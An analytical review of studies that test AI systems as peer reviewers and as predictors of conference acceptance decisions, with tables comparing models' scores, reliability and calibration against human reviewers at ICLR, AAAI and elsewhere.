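The AI reviews in AAAI's pilot contained no score or recommendation. In its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), AAAI told authors that the system would not estimate a paper's chances and that "decisions rest solely on humans". It described the AI review as factual and left "subjective judgments" to human reviewers. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a review that lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and assesses its significance already contains a good deal of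 judgement.

Strictly, the rule still allowed AAAI to test verdicts. The organisers could have had the system score every paper and kept the scores secret until the decisions were final. People would still have made every decision, and researchers could have compared those decisions with the system's 22,977 verdicts. But this would have gone against what AAAI had told authors, who might reasonably have objected to a hidden rating of their work.

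The pilot instead produced a survey of authors and committee members. It drew 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review from -2 to 2, and the AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria.

| Statement about the review | Advantage of AI reviews, in points |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
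| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | -0.38 |
| Contains technical errors | -0.22 |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | -0.11 |

About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

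These opinions come from volunteers, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Authors returned only 575 responses about AI reviews, at most one for every 40 papers. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews affected decisions.

The written comments are more revealing about verdicts. Biswas and colleagues sorted 320 of them by theme. The most common complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact, and another frequent one was a focus on minor issues. The system also did worse on significance in a test with planted flaws, catching 45% of the flaws in significance and 76% of the errors of correctness. The stage that dealt with significance had caught 53% of the significance flaws, so the system dropped some when it put together its final review. A reviewer who notices a serious problem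 but leaves it out has not weighed it properly, and a verdict depends on this weighing.

### Good reviews and poor verdicts

The case that AI can write good reviews is now fairly strong. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a service that began at Harvard and pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before they go to a journal. Of the 74 academics who answered a survey about the review they received, 88% rated its quality as high or very high.

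Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. The first time, it had only the paper and the guidelines that the human reviewers had followed. The second time, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews. It first listed each paper's relevant topics using only the paper, so that the reviews could not influence the list.

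The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on every criterion. They contained incorrect claims about a third as often and cited no invented sources. Former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which reviews were AI-written, and they also preferred the AI reviews.

Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models reason in similar ways, so one model may favour another's review for reasons a scientist would not share. Li adds that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they could not properly assess the scientific depth of the reviews.

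King and Worthington anticipated part of this. Besides using a judge from a different company, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether style explained the preference, and they checked the reviews' claims against the papers. These checks address polish and factual errors, but they do not rule out that both models share a mistaken idea of which problems matter most. That is a real possibility, because Kim and colleagues found that different AI reviewers' criticisms overlap far more than different human reviewers' criticisms do.

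Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by having 45 scientists with the right expertise spend 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews. On a composite measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from that reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

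The study's design may have helped the AI somewhat. Kim and colleagues told the models to raise at most five points, while the human reviews contained nearly nine on average. A reviewer who also lists typos and small queries will have a lower share of significant points, even if their main points are just as good. Authors may also judge reviews differently from outside experts. Li cites a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

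Neither result involved a verdict that anyone could check. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a particular standard, and the papers in Kim and colleagues' study had all been accepted.

A study at a cardiology journal, *AI as a peer reviewer*, did record recommendations. Editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written gave the AI reviews a higher total quality score (13.2 against 11.4). All 41 AI reviews recommended major revision (24) or rejection (17), whereas nine of the 77 human reviews recommended acceptance or minor revision. At the human rate, about five of the AI reviews would have done so. The AI reviewers may have been more severe, but their 17 rejections could still have been right. The editors' quality scores don't show whether they were.

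*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* tested both the text and the scores of the same reviews, which allows a more direct comparison. Three models reviewed 50 ICLR 2026 submissions, 21 accepted and 29 rejected. Each model's reviews covered more of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised than another human reviewer's did. Length explains part of this, but the models and humans still had similar coverage when the comparison allowed every reviewer the same number of points. The models' scores were not similarly close to the humans' scores.

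| Reviewer | Average length in words | Mean score, accepted papers | Mean score, rejected papers | Rank correlation with average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,447 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2,579 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,893 | 8.00 | 8.03 | -0.02 |
| Human reviewers | 454 | 5.18 | 3.65 | – |

Llama's reviews recovered a respectable share of the human criticisms, but it gave nearly every paper an 8. Measuring only how many human criticisms the reviews covered would have given little indication that Llama's scores were useless for sorting papers, or that GPT-5's were not. The sample is small, but the gap between GPT-5's 0.60 and Llama's roughly zero is too large to attribute to chance.

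Phan and colleagues compared reviews of accepted and rejected papers on a larger scale. They ran five AI reviewing systems on 600 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model broke each review into separate statements, checked every alleged flaw against the paper, and pooled the valid flaws from all the human and AI reviews. This let them calculate each reviewer's recall, the share of the pooled flaws it found. They also measured how well each review supported its arguments, whether it put serious flaws first, how constructive it was, and whether earlier literature backed its claims about novelty.

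No system was best on every measure, but several matched or beat the human reviews on at least one. Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews, and DeepReview was more constructive than the human reviews (0.64 against 0.56). Human reviewers' recall of critical flaws was about five percentage points higher for rejected papers than for accepted ones, with smaller differences in minor flaws and in the order of criticisms. Among the five AI systems, the only significant difference between rejected and accepted papers was in how DeepReview ordered its criticisms.

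Phan and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers apply "a largely uniform standard regardless of merit". This goes further than their evidence, because they measured properties of the reviews, not accept-or-reject decisions. Suppose an accepted paper has two critical flaws, a rejected one has six, and a system finds half of the flaws in each. Its recall is 0.5 for both papers, but it reports one flaw in the first and three in the second, which would help an editor tell them apart. A system that found every flaw in every paper would also have the same recall for accepted and rejected papers.

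The difference in the human reviews is also partly to be expected because, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge, those reviews informed the decisions and the AI reviews did not. One of the five systems, CycleReviewer, was trained partly to imitate human review scores, according to Wu and colleagues. None of PRISM's measures uses the scores it produces, so CycleReviewer could sort the 600 papers well or badly regardless of how its written reviews compare with human ones.

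## Scoring ICLR 2026 submissions by prompting alone

A general-purpose model can score a paper from instructions alone, without training on past reviews or decisions. Two studies from 2026 each tested this on 300 ICLR submissions. In both, the models' training data ended before ICLR released its decisions in January 2026, so no model could have memorised them.

### The AIPR system

Georgantas founded and runs AIPR, the commercial manuscript-review system tested here, and so stands to gain from a good result. As a safeguard, Georgantas pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses, measures and exclusion rules before comparing any scores with decisions, and later released the scores and analysis code. Outsiders can check how the scores relate to the decisions, but can't reproduce the scores because AIPR's instructions to the model remain secret.

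The sample consists of 150 rejected papers, 100 posters and 50 orals, all in the version that the reviewers first saw. AIPR makes two passes over each paper. In the first, the model follows about 2,200 words of instructions and gives five scores out of 100. In the second, it checks its comments against the paper and searches for missing references. A fixed formula then combines the five scores:

overall = (4 × novelty + 4 × applicability + 2 × rigour + 1 × clarity + 0.5 × citations) / 11.5

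Georgantas had set the weights earlier, using other manuscripts. The choice of weights matters little, since equal weights give the same AUROC. The citation score failed in this study, giving papers full marks regardless of their references, but its weight is so small that this hardly affected the ranking.

The cheaper GPT-5.4-mini scored all 300 papers, and GPT-5.4 scored 100 of them. Georgantas also gave those 100 papers to GPT-5.4 with a one-paragraph prompt instead of AIPR's instructions.

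| | AIPR with GPT-5.4-mini | AIPR with GPT-5.4 | One-paragraph prompt with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.82 (0.78–0.87) | 0.87 (0.79–0.93) | 0.80 (0.70–0.88) |
| Rank correlation with mean human rating | 0.52 | 0.60 | – |

AIPR's scores are clearly related to the decisions, and Georgantas ruled out some uninteresting explanations. Seventy of the papers had appeared on arXiv before the model's training ended, but leaving them out gives an AUROC of 0.83. Longer papers scored only slightly higher (the rank correlation between score and word count was 0.20). Georgantas could not rule out that some reviewers had used a language model to produce their ratings, in which case part of the agreement would be between one model and another.

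### Finding the weak papers

Georgantas mainly claims that a low score is useful for triage. The table divides the 300 papers into five bands by GPT-5.4-mini score. Its last column adjusts for the sample's artificial mix by using the actual proportions of rejected papers, posters and orals among the papers ICLR decided on.

| AIPR score | Rejected | Posters | Orals | Share rejected in the sample | Share rejected at ICLR's actual mix |
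|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 53 | 4 | 2 | 90% | 93% |
| 64–66 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 77% | 81% |
| 67–69 | 25 | 22 | 9 | 45% | 54% |
| 70–71 | 17 | 23 | 9 | 35% | 44% |
| 72–81 | 15 | 41 | 28 | 18% | 27% |

Georgantas calculates that ICLR would reject 95.7% of papers in the lowest band, compared with about 73% of all submissions. This is higher than the 93% in the table because Georgantas uses the official acceptance rate, which counts withdrawn papers that the sample leaves out. The table's figure is based on the 61% rejection rate among decided papers.

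Either figure is well above the base rate. A cut-off of 63 would flag about 3,200 of the 13,763 decided papers, of which ICLR rejected roughly 3,000 and accepted about 200. The estimate of 200 is uncertain, with a range of about 100 to 450, because it is based on only six accepted papers in the sample. The cut-off would also miss some 5,400 rejected papers. An editor could reasonably use it to choose which papers to look at first, but could not assume that the rest were good, since ICLR rejected more than a quarter of papers even in the highest band. Konan and colleagues likewise found that prompted models reliably flag only the papers that reviewers rated lowest.

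The right cut-off depends on the model. GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than GPT-5.4-mini, and its lowest band extended up to 70 points. ICLR rejected all 15 papers in that band. Georgantas had fixed a cut-off of 60 in advance as a check, and nearly every paper passed it with GPT-5.4. Balanced accuracy at that cut-off was 51%, hardly better than guessing, even though the same scores had an AUROC of 0.87.

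### What the system adds to the model

The one-paragraph prompt tells GPT-5.4 that the paper is for ICLR. It asks for a score from 0 to 100, higher for papers more likely to deserve acceptance, and a reason of one or two sentences. This prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.80.

AIPR's lead of 0.07 on the same papers has a 95% confidence interval from -0.01 to 0.16 (p = 0.09), so it did not meet the criterion Georgantas had set for calling AIPR better. With only 100 papers, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was at least 0.10, so AIPR could be clearly better or no better. Still, most of the ability to tell accepted from rejected papers evidently comes from the model. Georgantas sells AIPR, so this result goes against his interests, which perhaps makes it more credible.

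Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found something similar by counting comments. They took pairs of papers that differed in citations, decisions or ratings, and checked whether the weaker paper drew more criticisms. A single prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 80% of pairs right, as did the commercial system Reviewer3. The best combination of review system and model got 83%. The papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so their outcomes may have been in the models' training data.

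### Does the same paper get the same score twice?

AIPR's scores varied less from run to run than the bare prompt's. Georgantas ran both again on ten papers, with two usable re-runs each. The median standard deviation within a paper was 0.7 points for AIPR and 2.8 for the bare prompt. With two runs per paper, that means a paper's scores typically differed by about one point for AIPR and four for the bare prompt. The difference between the methods is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but ten papers are too few to say how large it is in general.

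Points on the two scales are also hard to compare because AIPR's scores are close together. With GPT-5.4-mini, more than half of the 300 papers scored between 64 and 71, so a one-point change can move a paper past many others. If the bare prompt's scores were spread four times as widely, the two methods would be equally good at keeping papers in the same order. Georgantas doesn't report how widely the bare prompt's scores were spread. An intraclass correlation would have settled the question because it takes the spread into account.

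Georgantas argues that the compression is an advantage because a stable number is easier to act on. But stability alone doesn't make a score useful, since a system that gave every paper a 70 would be even more stable.

Averaging repeated runs might also make the bare prompt more reliable, though Georgantas did not test this. AIPR with GPT-5.4 processes about 288,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per paper and the bare prompt about 37,000, so seven runs of the prompt use fewer tokens than one run of AIPR. If errors are independent across runs, averaging seven would reduce the standard deviation from 2.8 points to about 1.1.

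Other studies suggest that reliability varies a good deal between models. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review ten ICLR 2026 papers ten times each and score them from 1 to 10. The same models also scored 504 papers, half of them accepted.

| Model | Standard deviation between runs | Mean score on the 504 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 3.55 |
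| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 4.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 5.29 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.85 | 6.28 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 7.12 |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.49 | 8.02 |

Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, score ICLR 2025 papers three times from their abstracts. The intraclass correlation was 0.42, which is "poor" on Koo and Li's scale.

A model can score papers consistently and still predict their acceptance poorly. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were equally stable, but Claude predicted ICLR's decisions much better. The researchers converted each model's scores into probabilities of acceptance and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected). Lower is better, and giving every paper a 50% chance would score 0.250. Claude scored 0.215 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.243. Gemini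 3.5 Flash, by far the least stable of the six models, did slightly better than GPT-5.5 at 0.238.

The same caution applies to *APRES* (2026), which reports that committees of AI reviewers agree with each other more than the human committees at NeurIPS did.

### Where AIPR went wrong

Georgantas concludes that AI reviewing lacks reliability, not intelligence. But the errors Georgantas describes look like failures of judgement, which more consistent scoring would only repeat.

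AIPR gave 77 points to a rejected paper on training neural networks to design circuits. It described the paper as well written and well executed, apart from two overly strong claims. The human reviewers saw little new in the work, and one called it "an arguably trivial combination" of existing methods. Of AIPR's scores, novelty predicted the decisions least well, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.76 to 0.78 for rigour, applicability and clarity, although the formula gives novelty as much weight as any other score. Respondents to AAAI's survey had also complained that its AI reviews judged novelty poorly.

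Two orals scored lower than this rejected paper, at 74 and 75. AIPR objected that both papers' theoretical claims went further than their proofs or assumptions allowed. A human reviewer of one of them made much the same objection, calling the theory "a bit specious", but treated the flaw as less serious and gave the paper a 10.

Georgantas selected these few cases, so they can't show how common each kind of error is. Some errors are unavoidable for any system that only reads the paper. AIPR can't rerun an experiment, and Georgantas says it can't rework a proof either. For triage, a high score for a weak paper is the more harmful mistake, because nobody is prompted to look at the paper again. A low score for a strong paper takes up some of an editor's time.

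### Three providers on the same papers

AIPR's results come from one company's models, but Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026. They matched each oral with a poster and a rejected paper on a similar topic, so that a model could not do well just by scoring fashionable topics higher. Each model received ICLR's advice to reviewers, with web search turned off, and rated each paper once on the conference's six-step scale.

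| Median rating | Rejected | Posters | Orals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers significantly higher than rejected ones. Gemini's scores were generally the highest, and it gave 16 rejected papers an 8, a clear accept. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10.

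Other tests also found that some providers' models score more harshly than others. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' table, average scores for the same papers range from 3.55 to 8.02. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash inflated ratings of ICLR 2025 papers, while GPT-5.4 was more conservative.

The instructions can change severity just as much, evidently without making the model any better at ranking papers. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 ten versions of a reviewing prompt for 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. Adding an area chair's guidance, including the advice to choose the lower rating when undecided, reduced the model's average rating from 1.46 points above the human average to 0.20 above, while the rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. Another version included past score patterns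 and told the model to take a point or two off its first rating. This brought the average within 0.05 points of the human one, but the rank correlation was only 0.321. The model may have seen the 2024 decisions in training, which makes the correlations less trustworthy than the changes in severity.

We can't tell from the published statistics how well each of the three providers' models separated accepted from rejected papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez report the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which counts the pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper in which the accepted paper scores higher. With 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers there are 20,000 pairs, so random scoring would give a U of about 10,000. The four printed values, for the three models and the human reviewers, lie between 3,449.5 and 4,580. Taken literally, they mean that accepted papers scored lower, which contradicts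 the medians. They also can't be counts of the pairs in which the rejected paper scores higher, because the human ratings would then separate the two groups worst, yet their p-value is by far the smallest.

The values and the p-values fit 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers. The tests that compare one model with another also fit about 50 papers per category, not 100. Perhaps the analysis covered only half of the sample. Calculating an AUROC from these numbers would be unsafe until someone corrects them.

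Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez removed decision information from the PDFs before the models read them, which implies that at least some of the files were created after the decision. If so, the accepted papers may also have contained improvements made in response to the reviews. Georgantas avoided this risk by using the original submissions.

### Orals, posters and a fair human rival

Human reviewers rated orals significantly higher than posters, with a p-value of about 3 in a billion, but none of the three models did. GPT-5.4 and Claude rated the orals lower than the human reviewers had, while Gemini rated them higher.

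AIPR is also weak at ranking accepted papers. Based on the counts in its score bands, it scores a randomly chosen oral above a randomly chosen poster about 58% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing with so few papers. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the human ratings among accepted papers, compared with 0.29 among rejected ones. Some of this gap is expected because the ratings of accepted papers vary less.

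The models may have a slight ability to recognise orals, but these samples are too small to reveal it. If Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's tests did use only 50 papers per category, they had a good chance of detecting a difference only if orals scored higher than posters about 66% of the time or more. But a difference as large as the one in the human ratings would have shown up.

The human ratings had an advantage, though, because area chairs read them before making their recommendations. The same problem affected Jiang and Ng's comparison of human and AI scores. Some of the gap between orals and posters in the human ratings must exist because the ratings influenced which papers became orals, so the gap isn't good evidence that reviewers can recognise an outstanding paper and models can't.

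A fairer comparison is with a human reviewer whose rating is not part of the result being predicted. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set aside one reviewer per paper and measured how closely that reviewer and each model matched the average of the other reviewers, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, the human reviewer 0.835 and GPT-5.5 0.811.

Claude's lead over the human is less impressive than it looks, because this measure favors scores near the middle of the scale. ICLR's reviewers must choose scores two points apart, so they often miss the average by a point or more. A judge who gave every paper the same middling score could come close to most averages without distinguishing good papers from bad ones.

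Rank correlation avoids that problem. Huang and Zhou compared individual ICLR 2025 reviewers with the average of each paper's other reviewers and found a correlation of 0.445. AIPR's correlations of 0.52 and 0.60 with average ratings at ICLR 2026 are higher, but Georgantas's sample has a far larger share of orals than the conference did, which spreads out the ratings and makes papers easier to rank. On the other hand, the 2025 reviewers could see each other's ratings and adjust their own, whereas the 2026 ratings date from before the discussion. AIPR may well be as good as a single reviewer at ranking a mixed set of submissions. Neither Georgantas nor Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had independent reviewers rate the orals and posters, so we don't know whether experts with no influence on the decision would have told them apart any better than the models did.

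## Predicting acceptance: models trained on past decisions

A prompted model relies only on its general knowledge and its instructions to predict what a conference will accept. Researchers can also train a model on thousands of past submissions and the decision on each. Konan and colleagues did this with PaperScorer, a family of models that read a paper and answer "Accept" or "Reject".

### Removing the giveaways

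Past decisions are easy to collect, but it is hard to remove every clue that gives the decision away. An accepted paper usually has a final version with the authors' names on it, while a rejected paper stays anonymous. Konan and colleagues checked earlier datasets for such differences, and a model could do well on two of them without judging any research. One contained the ICLR 2022 papers used to test an early reviewer for the AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes papers about it. Every accepted paper in it showed its authors' names, compared with 0.6% of the rejected ones. In the other, from the DeepReview project, 79% of accepted papers but only 41% of rejected ones contained LaTeX code, which authors use to typeset papers.

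For PaperScorer, Konan and colleagues took the last anonymous version of each ICLR paper, which may include changes the authors made during the rebuttal. They deleted names, affiliations, acknowledgements, links to code, the reference list and everything after it. For ICLR 2024, the only public versions of accepted papers were the final ones, which included author details. A model that read images of the pages still did suspiciously well after the names were blanked out, probably because the added details had shifted the rest of the text on the page. The team therefore excluded that year.

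The dataset contained 24,888 papers from 2020–2023, 2025 and 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Models trained on data with the conference's real acceptance rate rejected too many papers, because rejection was the more common outcome.

### From a paper to a probability

Konan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, an open model old enough that its training data probably didn't include the ICLR 2025 decisions. They fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training, on papers paired with their decisions but without reviews or ratings. One version of the resulting model, PaperScorer, reads the extracted text, and another reads screenshots of the pages, including the figures.

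A language model gives every possible next token a probability. After fine-tuning, nearly all of it falls on two tokens, so the chance of acceptance is

p = P(Accept) / (P(Accept) + P(Reject))

If "Accept" gets 0.57 and "Reject" 0.38, p is 0.57/0.95, or 0.60. The model answers "Accept" when p is at least 0.5.

The table gives results on recent papers, again with equal numbers accepted and rejected. PaperScorer's arXiv figures come from versions trained on arXiv papers.

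| | Accuracy, ICLR | AUROC, ICLR | Accuracy, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer, page images | 68.3% | 0.74 | 77.5% |
| PaperScorer, text | 66.0% | 0.72 | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, page images | 65.6% | 0.67 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, page images | 65.1% | 0.69 | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.5, text | 64.4% | 0.68 | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5, page images | 63.4% | 0.69 | 68.3% |
| Simple features | 61.1% | – | 62.5% |

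The last row is a logistic regression on countable features of the text. The strongest predictor was length: longer papers were more likely to be accepted. Counting words and figures therefore closes more than half the gap between guessing and PaperScorer's 68% accuracy. The best possible accuracy on such a sample is probably only about 76% to 80%.

PaperScorer was slightly more accurate than the prompted models on ICLR papers. On papers that both had judged, it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 7.3. That lead is smaller than the 4.5-point drop in Gemini's accuracy when Konan and colleagues ran it a second time on a set of arXiv papers.

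GPT-5.5's training data ran to December 2025, so it could have included the ICLR 2025 decisions. Konan and colleagues asked the model about 200 ICLR papers. Its responses often presented the decision as remembered, but these recollections were no more accurate than chance. Its predictions were 58% accurate on the papers it recognised and 65% accurate on the others, so memorisation doesn't seem to have helped.

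### What the page images may add

Reading page images instead of text raised PaperScorer's accuracy by 2.3 points on ICLR papers and 3.3 on arXiv papers. Images keep the figures and layout that text extraction loses.

Konan and colleagues then shrank all the pages of each paper into a single picture. The underlying model could read only about 30% of the text in it, compared with 80% in full-size pages. Accuracy fell only to 66.1%, the same as the version given the full text. They conjecture that a paper's overall look predicts its acceptance, an idea known as "paper gestalt". But the small picture still shows the figures, and the words that stay readable may be the most informative ones, such as headings.

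Coloured text may also explain some of the gain from images. ICLR authors sometimes mark their rebuttal changes in colour, which shows up in images but not in extracted text. If authors with a good chance of acceptance revise more, the colour helps predict the outcome. It can't explain the whole gain, though, because images also helped with the arXiv papers, which have no such markings.

Other results suggest that the models rely more on general impressions than on close reading. A model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as one with 7 billion, and training and testing on papers with their pages in reverse order lowered performance by only about one point. Appearance can be a fair clue to quality, since careful researchers may well produce both better figures and better experiments, but authors can also improve a paper's appearance without improving the research.

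PaperScorer's score also correlates with later citations, about as strongly as the human rating does. For 678 papers from ICLR 2025, the rank correlation was about 0.25 for PaperScorer and 0.26 for the human rating. These papers have had little time to gather citations, so this is only an early sign.

### Why the 77% on arXiv is less trustworthy

arXiv doesn't record which papers a conference rejected, so Konan and colleagues had to infer it. They looked for papers that used a conference's template and searched for each title in the published proceedings. A paper that they couldn't find became an "implied reject". Some of these papers may have changed their title before publication, and others may never have gone to the conference at all.

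Random mistakes in the labels would make the task harder, but systematic differences between accepted papers and implied rejects could make it easier. Authors often upload an accepted paper after the reviews, with improvements the reviewers asked for, while an implied reject may be an early draft. The 77% may partly measure how well the model tells finished papers from unfinished ones.

The model's results elsewhere support this suspicion. On ICLR papers, where the rejections are certain, the arXiv-trained model got only 60.7%, slightly less than the simple features. According to Konan and colleagues, moving the cut-off doesn't fix this kind of failure because the model ranks the papers in the wrong order. On papers for the AAAI conference, PaperScorer was right nearly 90% of the time, while the prompted models were close to guessing. If AAAI's committees are nearly as inconsistent as those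 at NeurIPS, nobody should be able to predict 90% of their decisions. Konan and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation, but it seems likely that the two groups of files differ in some other way that explains the result.

### Papers in the middle

PaperScorer was most accurate on the papers that reviewers rated highest or lowest. For papers just below the middle of the ratings, it and every prompted model did little better than chance.

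A model that understood papers better might not predict decisions much better. In *Decoupling Scores and Text*, models given the reviewers' own ratings predicted about 91% of ICLR decisions correctly overall, but only about 50% for borderline papers with conflicting ratings. If even the ratings don't predict the outcome for these papers, it must depend largely on the discussion, the area chair or the space available, and little of that is in the paper.

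The probability helps here because it shows which predictions to trust. PaperScorer was at least 70% confident about roughly a third of ICLR papers, and nearly 80% of those predictions were correct. An editor could use the confident predictions for triage and ignore the rest.

### What an "Accept" is worth

PaperScorer's "Accept" is less reliable at a real conference than on the balanced test, where it had an accept recall of 69.2% and a reject recall of 67.4%. In Konan and colleagues' sample with a realistic mix, ICLR had accepted 31.3% of the papers. Out of 1,000 such papers, these recalls would give:

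| | ICLR accepted | ICLR rejected | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says "Accept" | 217 | 224 | 217/441 = 49% |
| Model says "Reject" | 96 | 463 | 463/559 = 83% |

The model did slightly worse on the realistic sample, where 47% of its "Accept" answers and 82% of its "Reject" answers were correct. It was right about 65.6% of all papers, but would have been right about 68.7% if it had rejected every one.

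The model's verdicts are still informative, since a paper it accepts has a 47% chance of getting in, compared with the usual 31%. But "accept" means that a paper is more likely than average to get in, not that it probably will. Multiplying the model's odds by the conference's odds of acceptance gives the real odds. For example, if the model gives a paper a 70% chance, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Multiplying by the conference's odds of 0.313/0.687 gives 1.06, or a probability of 52%. Konan and colleagues apply this correction after reducing the model's slight overconfidence. It cuts the average gap between predicted and actual acceptance from 13 percentage points to 2.

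The base rate also matters for one suggested use of PaperScorer. Konan and colleagues gave its predictions to Claude Code, an AI agent, which then reviewed 500 ICLR papers. The agent's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%. But ICLR had rejected 70% of these papers, so rejecting all of them would have been nearly as accurate.

### Similar rankings, very different decisions

Konan and colleagues also show how a model's severity can make its decisions worse even when its ranking of papers hardly changes. They ran GPT-5.5 in three ways on ICLR papers, half of which the conference had accepted.

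| How GPT-5.5 read the paper | Papers accepted | Accept recall | Reject recall | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page images | 74% | 0.87 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.69 |
| Text | 50% | 0.65 | 0.64 | 64% | 0.68 |
| As an agent that could open both | 10% | 0.15 | 0.95 | 55% | 0.67 |

The agent ranked papers almost as well as the other set-ups, but it rejected nearly every paper. GPT-5.5's own decisions leaned towards rejection, so Konan and colleagues adjusted its cut-off using a small set of papers. The 74% apparently comes from an overcorrection in that adjustment.

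Changing the instructions also changes how severe a model is. They told an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to be critical and to prefer rejection when uncertain. Its accept recall fell from 70% to 26% and its reject recall rose from 33% to 76%, while its accuracy stayed close to 50%. The choice of model matters as much. *GUIDE* (2025) ran the AI Scientist's reviewing agent on ICLR 2025 papers with three different models, which accepted 17%, 69% and 85% of them, compared with a true acceptance rate of 31.7%.

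Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, found even more leniency when they asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from the PeerRead dataset. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini accepted more than 98% of the manuscripts. The acceptance rates of o3 and GPT-5 were close to the human benchmark of about 67%.

The 137 manuscripts came from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, contrasts the models' leniency with the conference's acceptance rate of less than 25%. That comparison is fair only if the manuscripts were typical submissions, and the human benchmark of 67% suggests that they weren't. The human benchmark is the better standard, and four of the models were still far too lenient by it.

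A model can accept papers at the same rate as humans but choose different ones. Two judges who each accept 67% of papers at random will agree on 56% of them (0.67² + 0.33²). Verma and Landrum report that all six models, including o3 and GPT-5, had extremely poor accuracy, precision and recall. They presumably measured something finer than accept-or-reject decisions, because a model that accepts nearly everything has a recall close to 100% on accepted papers.

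Verma and Landrum suspect that the models' values make them lenient. On a psychological questionnaire, the answers of all six models favoured concern for others and openness to change. These shared values may encourage leniency in general, but they don't easily explain why o3 and GPT-5 rejected a third of the papers while the other four rejected almost none.

### Two claims of near-human accuracy

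In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had one open model, gpt-oss-120b, review each paper in several roles. For example, the "theorist" looked for formal rigour and the "empiricist" for sound experiments. Another agent then combined the reviews into a decision. The system's decisions were correct for 81.8% of 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

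The sample made the task unusually easy. Sahu and colleagues included all 213 orals and all 380 "spotlights", the next tier of accepted papers, but only 300 of 3,115 posters. The top two tiers therefore made up 66% of the accepted papers in the sample, compared with 16% at the conference. Nearly half of the papers on the other side were ones that authors had withdrawn, which are mostly weak. The sample thus had fewer borderline papers than a real batch of submissions. (The human reviewers again had the advantage of influencing the decisions.)

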